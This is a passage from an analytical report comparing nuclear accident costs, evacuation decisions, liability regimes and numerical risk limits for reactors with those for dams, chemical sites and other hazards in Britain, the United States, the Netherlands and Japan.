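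The main objection is that officials had to order the first evacuations without these data. At Fukushima they did not know which way the wind would blow or whether the pools of used fuel would catch fire. Evacuating people who would have received only a small dose is a different mistake from leaving people to receive a large one. Given what officials knew, the first evacuation was reasonable, even if they carried it out badly.

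That defence weakens with time. Surveyors had mapped the contamination within months, and by 1990 the Soviet authorities had four years of measurements. Officials could have used the measured doses to decide separately whether to keep people away for years. One of the regulators in the discussion that Nuttall and colleagues organised made the same distinction between a prepared emergency plan and near-permanent relocation. The regulators tended to see several responses to Fukushima as overreactions. Their agreement is not fully independent support for the J-value, because the discussion was part of the same research programme.

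The J-value has other gaps. It uses averages, but young children gain more from leaving than older people because they have more years in which a cancer could develop. It leaves out a family's wish not to raise children on contaminated ground. In its basic form, it also leaves out the distress and deaths that relocation causes, which would strengthen the case against moving people. Accounting for all of these might change the result for some families with infants, but the second Chernobyl relocation would still be hard to justify.

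If Thomas and colleagues are right, a good part of the cost of both accidents came from the response. Comparisons should still count that cost against nuclear power, as they do the evacuation deaths, for as long as governments plan to evacuate. A country that planned shorter evacuations, and had some reason to think the public would accept them, could fairly use a lower figure.

### Other ways of losing land

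People who consider reactors a special case often argue that no other kind of power station can make a district uninhabitable for generations.

Dam builders deliberately flood land and displace the people living there. Lake Volta in Ghana covers about 8,500 square kilometres, more than all the land still closed after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and 80,000 people had to move to make way for it. China moved about 1.3 million people for the Three Gorges dam. In 2000 the World Commission on Dams estimated that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people worldwide, compared with roughly half a million for the two reactor accidents.

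Nuclear power also compares well on land lost per unit of electricity. Nuclear accidents have left about 5,100 square kilometres still closed, and the world's reactors have generated more than 100,000 terawatt-hours, so the loss is about 5 hectares per terawatt-hour. The Three Gorges Dam flooded 632 square kilometres and generates around 95 terawatt-hours a year. Over sixty years that would be about 11 hectares per terawatt-hour, and few dams are as productive.

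Mining and chemicals have also driven people out and contaminated land. Germany's lignite mines displaced more than 100,000 people. An underground coal fire has been burning at Centralia in Pennsylvania since 1962, and nearly everyone has left. Asbestos waste has closed about 470 square kilometres around Wittenoom in Western Australia, one and a half times the size of the area in Fukushima still under evacuation orders. A dioxin leak at Seveso in Italy in 1976 forced more than 700 people out of their homes. In Martinique and Guadeloupe, a banned banana pesticide will stay in much of the farmland for decades at least, but people still live there.

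Climate damage will probably take more land than all of these. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects about a billion people to be at risk from coastal hazards by mid-century. No one can trace a village's flooding to a particular coal plant, so coal plants don't have to plan for evacuating flooded villages.

Reactor accidents are unusual among causes of land loss because they happen without warning and the wind determines which land is contaminated. A reservoir has a known shoreline, so its builders can pay residents and move them before the water rises, although they have often done this badly. At Fukushima the wind blew most of the radioactivity out to sea. During the crisis the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave or wanted to. An average based on two accidents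 is a poor guide to such a case, particularly when a few events dominate the total cost. The closest equivalent is the failure of a large dam above a city, but the land would be usable again once the water had gone.

### Who has to pay

Most countries with reactors have special laws on compensation for nuclear accidents. Heffron, Ashley and Nuttall (2016), in *The global nuclear liability regime post Fukushima Daiichi*, set out the principles that the main treaties share. The operator must pay even if it did nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. Victims can claim only from the operator, so they normally cannot claim from a supplier, such as the firm that built a faulty valve. In return, the law limits how much the operator owes and how long people have to claim. The operator must carry insurance or another financial guarantee up to a set amount.

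Victims benefit because they need to prove only that the accident caused their loss, and they know whom to sue. Suppliers benefit even more. India's 2010 law left suppliers partly exposed to liability, largely because of the memory of Bhopal, and Heffron and colleagues report that the uncertainty deterred foreign investors.

The American law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, was the first of its kind. In March 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065. Since 2024 each reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but the Act does not guarantee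 that they will be paid.

Fukushima's costs, excluding dismantling the reactors, are about $105 billion. The American fund would have covered about 15 per cent of that. European cover is much smaller. Under the revised Paris and Brussels conventions, which took effect in 2022, the operator provides at least €700 million, its government raises the total to €1.2 billion, and the other member states contribute up to €300 million more.

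An oil company drilling off the American coast also faces strict liability. It owes the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, plus damages up to a cap of about $168 million. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. It was $75 million in 2010, when BP waived it after its spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal fund, financed by a tax on each barrel of oil, can pay some claims that the company does not.

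American chemical plants generally have no cap on their liability, but no general federal law requires them to insure against deaths among their neighbours. When a fertiliser store exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, it killed 15 people and wrecked much of the town. The owner had $1 million of liability insurance. People harmed by a chemical plant can in theory claim for all their losses, but there may be nobody able to pay.

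### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, wrote *Liability reform and oil spills* soon after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The paper argues that caps on nuclear and oil companies' liability let the companies keep the profits in good years while taxpayers and local residents bear the worst losses. Earth Track would prefer to abolish the caps, reasoning that insurance against disasters should be cheap if they are as unlikely as the industry maintains.

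It also questions whether the American fund is worth its stated size. Owners pay their contributions over about seven years, which at the time reduced a nominal $10 billion to about $7.6 billion in present value. The same discount would reduce today's $16 billion to about $12 billion. An accident might also force other reactors to shut while their owners owed these contributions, which would be $500 million a year for a company with twenty reactors. Earth Track also pointed out that the required private insurance was lower, after inflation, than in 1957. That is still true, since the original $60 million would be nearly $700 million today.

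Economists disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell calculated in 1990 that it was worth $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected that method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

Most of the disagreement is about how likely a very large accident is. An accident that cost $105 billion outside the plant would exceed the American liability cap by $90 billion. If it happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected uncovered loss would be $9 million per reactor each year, or about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. At once in 100,000 reactor-years, it would be $900,000, or about a hundredth of a cent. Even the higher figure would not make a working reactor uncompetitive, so these estimates give little support to Vanderheiden's claim that nuclear power needs the liability limits to compete.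 But a real insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because nobody can verify the probability and the loss could be several times larger.

Defenders of the cap reply that removing it would change little, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Japan is a test case because its law sets no limit on an operator's liability. In 2011 it required a guarantee of only 120 billion yen per site, less than 1 per cent of what the accident has cost outside the plant, and private insurance did not cover earthquakes or tsunamis. The state kept TEPCO in business so that it could go on paying, and a state-backed body now holds more than half of the votes in the company.

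Japan's Board of Audit examined the arrangement in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) reports that the state had given TEPCO 11.5 trillion yen by March 2026 and had recovered about 3.6 trillion. Japan's nuclear operators together contribute 194.6 billion yen a year, about two-thirds of it from companies that had no part in the accident. TEPCO pays a further charge that varies with its profits and was 40 billion yen for the latest year. The plan also relies on selling the state's TEPCO shares at an average of 1,500 yen, but they averaged 615 yen in the year to March 2026. The state will recover its money in the 2050 financial year if everything goes to plan, or in 2065 if the share price and the extra charge stay at their current levels.

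Taxpayers cover the interest on the state's borrowing. This interest was almost nothing while Japanese rates were near zero, but the auditors calculated that it would be about 102 billion yen a year at the rates of March 2026. TEPCO lost 454 billion yen in the year to March 2026 because of charges for dismantling the reactors, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026). In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, which they could never have done, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

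So the public still bore part of the cost, even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited. But unlimited liability kept TEPCO paying long after a company with capped liability could have stopped. It also cost shareholders most of their investment, which gives other owners a reason to be careful. BP, a much richer company, paid for its spill without a rescue. The argument that bankruptcy limits what an owner can pay is therefore strongest for small owners and the very largest accidents.

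The subsidy argument applies to chemical companies as well. In practice, the owner of the store in West could pay only up to the value of its assets and its $1 million insurance policy, and there was no industry fund to compensate its neighbours. If the nuclear cap is a subsidy, so is letting a company store explosives beside a school with almost no insurance. A government that wanted to remove both subsidies could require every hazardous site to insure against a realistic accident, and charge it a yearly fee for losses above the insured amount that the state would end up paying. At the accident rates used above, the fee for an American reactor would be between $900,000 and $9 million a year.

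## Numerical risk limits for nuclear plants and for other hazards

Before a plant opens, a regulator has to decide how unlikely an accident must be. Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have set figures for this for reactors, and Britain and the Netherlands have also set them for other hazardous sites. The main European and American rules for chemical plants contain no such figures.

### Britain's tolerability framework

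In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, applied to build the Sizewell B reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry and reported in 1987. According to ONR, he found that the Board's design criteria differed from the principles that nuclear inspectors used to judge its plants. He recommended that the two sides remove the avoidable differences and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish its thinking on risk for discussion.

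As a result, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to every industry. Britain's general test for industrial risk therefore began as a test for reactors. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers large chemical sites, also traces its approach to the nuclear document.

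ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) defines the framework's three regions of risk. An unacceptable risk is too high to allow outside exceptional circumstances. A tolerable risk is one people will live with for some benefit, as long as it is properly controlled and reduced further when possible. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that inspectors normally stop asking for improvements.

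Each boundary is one person's chance of dying in a year. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both. HSE chose these figures by comparison with risks that people already ran. In 1988, the average person's chance of dying on British roads was roughly 1 in 10,000. The roads have since become about four times safer, but the 1 in 10,000 boundary has not changed.

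The regions are policy and have no legal force. The law requires employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) in all three, so an employer whose plant has a risk below 1 in a million still has a duty to make cheap improvements. A plant in the unacceptable region does not always have to close. ONR thinks some old nuclear waste stores are already in that region or heading towards it. Emptying them raises the risk for a while, but leaving them to decay would be worse.

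Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, report that British industry widely uses these boundaries. They add that the framework is clear about the risk to one person but offers only guidance on accidents that kill many.

### From a risk to a dose

Inspectors cannot measure a one-in-a-million risk of death, but they can estimate a dose. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* converts one to the other using the usual LNT figure of 5 per cent per sievert:

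0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

The objective for people living off the site, below which inspectors stop pressing for improvements, is a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. The 2.2 mSv a year that people in Britain receive from natural sources carries an estimated yearly risk of about 1 in 9,000. If an employer caused that risk, it would fall just inside the unacceptable region.

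The legal limit of 1 mSv a year for a member of the public corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000. It is twice as strict as HSE's general boundary of 1 in 10,000.

For workers, a one-in-a-million annual risk corresponds to a dose of about 0.025 mSv a year, which ONR considers well below what is practicable for people who routinely work with radiation. It set their objective at 1 mSv a year instead, which carries a risk about 40 times the broadly acceptable level. In 2006 the regulator halved the objective from 2 mSv because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimate of the harm per millisievert had hardly changed. The objectives therefore depend partly on what the industry has shown it can achieve.

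The public figure may soon change too. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, would raise it from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. It would also rename the objectives "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that inspectors use them to decide where to look and that they are not targets for companies. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) explains that the regulator considered likely doses around old and new nuclear sites and how accurately those doses can be measured.

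At 5 per cent per sievert, a dose of 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million, yet the draft still puts the edge of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million. The new 0.1 mSv figure is easier to measure and to defend as a use of inspectors' time, but it no longer follows from the framework.

For accidents, the dose must also be weighted by its probability, because it may never happen. ONR divides the possible doses to someone living near the plant into bands and sets the highest yearly frequency it tolerates for each. The table gives these frequencies and the risk of death if every accident gave the top dose in its band.

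| Dose to a neighbour | Limit on frequency | Yearly risk of death at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | once a year | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1–10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 100,000, assuming that everyone dies |

The total risk is 30 in 100,000, but allowing for wind and weather reduces it to about 2 in 100,000, because the wind blows towards any one house only some of the time. Each dose step up to 1,000 mSv permits the same risk, so a dose ten times larger must be ten times less frequent. Every objective is a hundred times lower than the corresponding limit.

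### Reading an FN curve

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people can die in one accident, so regulators use an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

Suppose a chemical plant can have three kinds of fatal accident. A leak that kills 2 people happens once in 1,000 years, a fire that kills 20 once in 10,000 years, and a gas cloud that kills 200 once in 50,000 years.

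| Number of deaths, N | Accidents that kill at least N | Yearly frequency, F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | leak, fire and gas cloud | 1 in 890 |
| 3–20 | fire and gas cloud | 1 in 8,300 |
| 21–200 | gas cloud | 1 in 50,000 |
| More than 200 | none | 0 |

The curve can only fall or stay level as N rises, since every accident that kills 20 people has also killed at least 3. Adding up F for every value of N from 1 to 200 gives the expected deaths, here 0.008 a year. Half of that comes from the gas cloud, the rarest of the three. Analysts usually draw the graph with each division representing a tenfold change, because deaths and frequencies both cover a wide range.

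A regulator can then draw a criterion line across the graph and require the whole curve to stay below it. The usual form is

F = C ÷ N^a

where C sets the height of the line and a its steepness. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. Whether larger accidents deserve the steeper line is a moral question that the graph cannot answer.

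Britain uses single points instead of a full line. For industry in general, HSE's 2001 document proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it could happen more than once in 5,000 years. The gas cloud at the invented works would kill more than 50 people once in 50,000 years, a tenth of the limit, so the works passes. At a nuclear site, accidents that kill 100 or more people must not happen more than once in 100,000 years. The same works would fail that test, at twice the limit.

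Some sites do not meet even the general criterion. Before 2010, HSE estimated the societal risk around Britain's major chemical hazard sites, of which there were about 1,400. By its estimate, about 50 of them had a greater than 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that could harm 50 or more people.

### How much stricter is the nuclear limit?

The two frequencies apply to accidents of different sizes, so the 20-fold difference between them overstates how much stricter the nuclear limit is. If an accident with twice as many deaths has to be half as frequent, HSE's criterion becomes 1 in 10,000 for 100 deaths, and the nuclear limit is ten times stricter. With the steeper kind of line, HSE's criterion becomes 1 in 20,000, and the nuclear limit is five times stricter. ONR also has an objective of 1 in 10 million for accidents of this size, a hundred times below its limit.

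The real difference is probably greater than ten, because the nuclear limit covers eventual deaths as well as immediate ones. At a risk of death of 5 per cent per sievert, 100 deaths correspond to a collective dose of 2,000 person-sieverts, which could result from 20 million people each receiving 0.1 mSv. That is a very different event from an explosion that kills 100 people on the spot. Assessments of chemical sites mostly cover deaths from the blast, the fire or the gas itself, and seldom include illnesses that appear decades later.

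The regulator gives two main reasons for its figure. The first is a precedent from 1990, when Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, concluded that an accident causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. The second is that the number of deaths stands in for harms the target does not measure, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs. The regulator had earlier limited releases of two particular radioactive substances, but could not find a good equivalent for sites where other substances mattered more.

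The second reason is partly persuasive, since the costs of evacuation and lost land at Fukushima were far out of proportion to the deaths from radiation. But it would justify a similar allowance for any chemical works or dam that could ruin land or force a town to evacuate. The calculated number of cancers is also a poor measure of how much land an accident would close, because it depends heavily on how many people live downwind, including people far outside any area that might be evacuated.

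ONR's method of counting deaths also has problems. ONR expects most of the 100 deaths to come from very low doses to very large populations, but it also warns against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses, and it doesn't fully reconcile the two. It does limit the calculation to the next 100 years and to people in the United Kingdom, so deaths in Ireland or France would not count. The 2026 draft's wording, deaths "due to exposure to ionising radiation", would exclude nearly everyone who died as a result of the Fukushima accident.

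Operating experience is far too short to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000, so inspectors compare the limit with a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They use the result to help decide whether a plant needs closer study.

The 2026 draft keeps the 100-death figures for now. Fingleton's review had argued that the government should define tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The government's expert panel was due to report by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, but ONR was still waiting for the findings at the end of July. ONR planned to publish the new principles by the end of the year and to update its risk framework after receiving the panel's report.

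The draft also contains a requirement with no numerical limit. Companies should show that they have "practically eliminated" large releases of radioactivity, and releases that would occur before people could take shelter or leave. They can show either that such a release is physically impossible or that it is extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". The wording follows international guidance. Unlike a frequency limit alone, the requirement makes companies justify their confidence in an estimate as well as the estimate itself.

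### The American safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in August 1986, four months after Chernobyl. It wanted reactors to add nothing significant to the risks Americans already faced, and defined a significant addition as more than 0.1% of those risks.

The first goal is that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The NRC put the risk from other accidents at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal is 1 in 2 million a year. The second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles. About 2 Americans in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the plant should add an annual risk of no more than 1 in 500,000.

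A goal defined this way rises and falls with the other risks. The rate of accidental death in the United States is now about 50% higher than in 1986, largely because of drug overdoses. Taken literally, the first goal would allow reactors to pose a greater risk as overdose deaths increased. In practice, the NRC's staff have kept using the original figure.

Checking the goals directly requires a level 3 PSA, which depends on assumptions about weather and evacuation, so the NRC uses two simpler targets instead. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, meaning one that occurs before people nearby can leave, less than once in 100,000.

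Dividing each goal by its stand-in shows how much room this leaves:

- If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the cancer goal allows each accident to give people within ten miles an average 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. At 5 per cent per sievert, that is a dose of 400 mSv, far more than the people evacuated from around Fukushima received.
- If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the goal for early deaths holds as long as fewer than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile die.

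A plant that meets the two targets will therefore normally meet the goals by a wide margin. It is harder to say whether American plants meet the targets. The industry's figure for core damage, about 1 in 50,000, is well below the target, but the rate from the worldwide record, which includes older and foreign designs, is 1 in 4,000, which is above it.

For one person living nearby, the American goals are much stricter than the British limits. The American goal for early deaths is 200 times lower than the level of accident risk that Britain calls unacceptable, although the NRC considers an average neighbour and ONR the most exposed one. But the NRC has no goal for the total number of deaths or for contaminated land. Its cancer goal covers only people within ten miles, although those farther away would probably account for most of the calculated cancers after a large release.

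ONR treats the large-release targets used in other countries as equivalent to its own 100-death target. The American figure of 1 in 100,000 matches the British limit, but it applies to each reactor, while the British limit covers a whole site. A site with four reactors could therefore have four times the risk under the American rule.

### The Dutch line

The Netherlands is small and crowded, with a large chemical industry close to its cities. After a fireworks store exploded in Enschede in 2000 and killed 23 people, the government wrote its risk limits for hazardous sites into law. The main limit forbids building a house, school or hospital anywhere that a person standing without shelter all year would have more than a 1 in a million chance of being killed by an accident at the site.

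This binding Dutch limit equals the level at which British inspectors stop pursuing a risk further. Britain is stricter than this comparison suggests, because HSE also advises councils on building near chemical sites, and its outer planning zones include places where the chance of a dangerous dose of heat, blast or gas is below 1 in a million.

The Dutch also drew an FN line with a steepness of 2. Accidents that killed 10 or more people were to happen less than once in 100,000 years, those that killed 100 or more less than once in 10 million years, and those that killed 1,000 or more less than once in a billion years. The invented chemical works would be far above the line, since its gas cloud would kill 200 people and is 800 times as frequent as the line allows for that many deaths. The line was a guide, so local authorities could approve a site above it if they explained why. A planning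 law that took effect in 2024 replaced the line with mapped zones in which councils have to consider the danger of fire, explosion or poisonous gas.

Dutch nuclear law has used the same numbers for reactor licences as the Netherlands uses for chemical sites, with a risk of 1 in a million for one person and a group limit that falls steeply as the number of deaths rises. Both sets of rules count only direct deaths in the group limit. The Netherlands therefore never required a lower number for reactors than for chemical works, though it made the group limit binding only for reactors. Its guide for a chemical accident with 100 deaths was, on paper, a hundred times stricter than Britain's nuclear limit. The British limit also includes later cancers, so the true difference is smaller, and the British limit could even be the stricter one for some accidents.

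### Rules without a number

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the dioxin leak at Seveso, covers about 12,000 sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. For chlorine, the basic duties begin at 10 tonnes and the stricter ones at 25. The directive explicitly excludes radiation hazards.

Every site must have a policy for preventing major accidents. The larger ones must also write a safety report, review it at least every five years, and prepare emergency plans. Governments must inspect the sites and keep suitable distances between them and homes, but the directive does not define a suitable distance or a tolerable risk. The Dutch used their one-in-a-million limit to meet the distance requirement, while German guidance mostly recommends distances based on a standard leak, regardless of how often such a leak might happen.

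The United States has two main sets of rules for accidents at chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rules have covered workers since 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules have covered people living nearby since 1996. Companies that hold more than a listed amount of certain chemicals must study what could go wrong, maintain their equipment and plan for emergencies. The EPA also requires them to calculate a worst case, in which the largest tank or pipe loses its contents, and estimate how many people live within reach of the gas or blast. It does not require them to estimate the probability of such an accident. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list when a stockpile of it exploded in West, Texas, in 2013.

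The EPA does use a numerical benchmark for cancer-causing chemicals that factories emit in normal operation. It generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, then considers whether to go lower. A person who received 0.02 mSv from a British nuclear site every year for 80 years would have a lifetime risk of about 1 in 12,500. The British nuclear objective and the American chemical benchmark are therefore close for routine emissions, although the British figure is for deaths and the American one is for cancer cases.

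| Who sets it | For whom or what | Yearly level | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, all industries | One worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 | Guidance |
| HSE, all industries | One member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Guidance |
| HSE, all industries | Accidents with 50 or more deaths | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 | Guidance |
| ONR, normal operation | One person off the site | Limit 1 mSv; objective 0.02 mSv (0.1 mSv proposed) | Only the limit is binding |
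| ONR, nuclear accidents | One person off the site | Limit 1 in 10,000; objective 1 in a million | Guidance |
| ONR, nuclear accidents | Accidents with 100 or more deaths | Limit 1 in 100,000; objective 1 in 10 million | Guidance |
| NRC | Average person within a mile | Early death, 1 in 2 million | Policy goal |
| NRC | People within ten miles | Fatal cancer, 1 in 500,000 | Policy goal |
| NRC | Each reactor | Core damage, 1 in 10,000; large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Guidance |
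| Netherlands, hazardous sites | One person at a nearby home | 1 in a million | Binding |
| Netherlands, hazardous sites | Accidents with 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million | Guide until 2024 |
| EU, Seveso III | Neighbours of chemical sites | None | – |
| US chemical rules | Workers and neighbours | None for accidents | – |

In Britain, the limit on individual risk from accidents is the same for someone living beside a reactor as for someone living beside a chemical works. The British limits differ for nuclear plants mainly when an accident could kill many people at once. In the United States, reactor owners have to compare the chance of an accident with a target, but chemical plant owners don't. Not setting a target for chemical plants has a practical advantage, because many chemical companies lack the data for a good estimate and a badly calculated frequency could hide a danger. But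 it also means that a chemical plant could pose a hundred times the risk of a nearby reactor without breaking any numerical limit.

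## Rules that require risk to be cut below the limit, and what they cost

British employers have to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) even when they meet every numerical limit. The cost depends on how regulators and companies decide whether an improvement is worth the money. Critics of nuclear regulation say that regulators and companies often don't consider that question for reactors.

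### When an owner can refuse

The British test comes from a case about a miner, Mr Edwards, who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway gave way. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway would cost too much. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled against the Board, holding that an owner can leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble of removing it would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The test now applies to all employers, because the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires them to do what is "reasonably practicable".

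The courts never put a number on "gross". Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice, an owner can refuse a safety measure when the risk is at the upper limit only if the cost is about ten times the benefit. When the risk is at the objective, the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements, the cost only has to exceed the benefit. HSE gave similar figures to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s: a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high ones and up to 3 for workers.

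Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and a new safety system would halve their risk for forty years. The British government values preventing one death at about £2 million.

| | Risk at the limit | Risk at the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk before the change | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Deaths prevented in 40 years | 2 | 0.02 |
| Value of preventing them | £4 million | £40,000 |
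| Multiplier | 10 | 1 |
| Most the owner has to spend | £40 million | £40,000 |

The owner of the riskier plant may have to spend £20 million per death prevented, ten times what the government would spend to prevent a death on the roads. One argument for the multiplier is that people whose risk is at the limit bear an unusually large risk for everyone else's benefit, and another is that the risk estimate may be too low. The argument against it is that the government could prevent ten deaths with the same £20 million by spending it on measures that cost £2 million per death prevented. HSE also applies the gross disproportion test to chemical sites, so the multiplier can't by itself explain why reactors cost more to make safe.

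The law is less settled than the practice. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about knitting workers who had lost their hearing, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* that any change to the test would matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

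ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. ONR treats ALARA as broadly equivalent to ALARP, but the Commission asks only for proportionate decisions. Fingleton found that no other country uses a gross disproportion test.

American law puts more of the burden on the regulator. Since the 1980s, the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing reactor would add substantial protection and be worth its cost. But it can impose measures it considers necessary for adequate protection regardless of cost. After Fukushima, NRC staff wanted filters on the emergency vents of about thirty older reactors. They calculated that the cost would exceed the measurable benefit, but argued that an extra layer of protection was worth having anyway. The commissioners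 ordered stronger vents but did not require the filters.

### How an improvement becomes a requirement

British employers usually show that they have done enough to control a risk by following "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods. This saves a small firm from calculating the risk of every ladder. Fingleton argues that for reactors, it makes requirements stricter over time without letting them loosen again.

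A device can spread from plant to plant without anyone having to compare its cost with its benefit. A company fits it at one plant, perhaps because it was cheap there. Inspectors then know that it is practicable and mention it when they assess the next design. The next designer could argue that it isn't worth fitting, but arguing might take months and fitting it might take weeks, so the designer gives in. Two plants now have it, which makes it harder for a third designer to refuse.

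Fingleton gives two examples from Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design that British regulators assessed in the 2010s. The first is its used-fuel pool, which is on the building's upper operating floor, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected because workers would have to lift heavy loads a long way. At Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, the limit on lifts is 30 centimetres. The alternatives that the inspectors raised included a 230-metre ramp, which would have meant redesigning the whole site, and some would have increased the risk. The regulator accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument.

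The second example is a set of high-efficiency air filters for the fuel-handling area and the radioactive waste building. Fingleton says they reduced emissions by the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, which is 0.0001 mSv a year for a member of the public. Under LNT, this reduction lowers a neighbour's yearly risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million, which is worth about a penny a year at £2 million per death. If 100,000 people all received the full benefit for sixty years, the filters would be worth £60,000. Fingleton calls the filters expensive but gives no price. Filtering the exhaust of two large buildings must cost far more than £60,000.

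The filters are the stronger example, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The dispute over lifting is harder to judge, because dropping a heavy fuel container from a great height is a real hazard and it is an inspector's job to ask how a designer would prevent it. The reactor passed its assessment in 2017, and Hitachi gave up its plan to build two of them in Wales because it could not agree on the financing, rather than because of either episode.

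Companies can sometimes avoid ever-stricter requirements by arguing against them. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, persuaded regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. This seldom happens, and Fingleton blames companies as much as inspectors. Companies often lack the experts to make a numerical case, and some newcomers fear that arguing would damage their reputation with the regulator.

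ONR cites a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of its stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately. Only 150 people responded, and companies that fear offending an inspector may also avoid criticising ONR in a survey. Still, this much agreement would be surprising if regulators routinely made absurd demands.

Standards also ought to rise when safety gets cheaper. Airbags were once a luxury, and a car without them would now be unacceptable. A ratchet becomes wasteful when it spreads a measure to plants where it costs much more or prevents much less harm than it did at the first one. The problem extends beyond reactors. The Hazards Forum complains in *Risk regulation and innovation* that the safety documents for offshore oil and gas platforms are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

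### What regulators pay to prevent a death

The NRC uses a price of $5,200 for each person-rem of radiation dose that a measure would prevent. A rem is an older unit equal to 10 mSv, so 100 person-rem make one person-sievert. The price can be converted into dollars per death with the usual LNT figure:

$5,200 × 100 ÷ 0.05 = $10.4 million per death

The NRC worked in the other direction, starting from $9 million per death, in 2014 dollars, and a slightly higher cancer risk of 5.8 per cent per sievert. The US Department of Transportation was using a little over $9 million for road deaths at the time, so officially, preventing a death from radiation is worth about as much in the United States as preventing one on the roads. In 1975 the NRC's price was $1,000 per person-rem, or about $4,400 in 2014 dollars, so it has not risen much faster than inflation.

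The best-known comparison of actual measures is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, which Tammy Tengs and colleagues published in 1995. They collected estimates for 587 American measures and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, a category that included radiation. They concluded that the United States could save many more lives with the same money.

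Their survey is now useful mainly as history. Many of the estimates were forecasts made before anyone had adopted the measure, and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling later showed that many of the environmental rules never took effect. Pollution control often costs less than forecast. The survey also counted only lives saved, leaving out illness and damage to nature. A high median for proposals is also a poor guide to what the government spent, since some of the most expensive proposals may have failed because of their cost.

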